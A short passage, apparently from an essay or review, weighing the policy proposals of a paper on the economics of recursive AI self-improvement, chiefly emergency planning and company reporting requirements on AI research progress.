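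There is a case for preparing even if an explosion is unlikely. A 10% chance would justify emergency plans if the paper is right about the dangers, although costly limits on the speed of progress need stronger support. Reporting requirements are the easiest of the paper's proposals to defend, because sceptics want the data too. Naam says better data are needed, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists figures that companies could publish: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It also proposes a trial of how much more research people complete when they get a better model, which would directly measure the third number in the loop.
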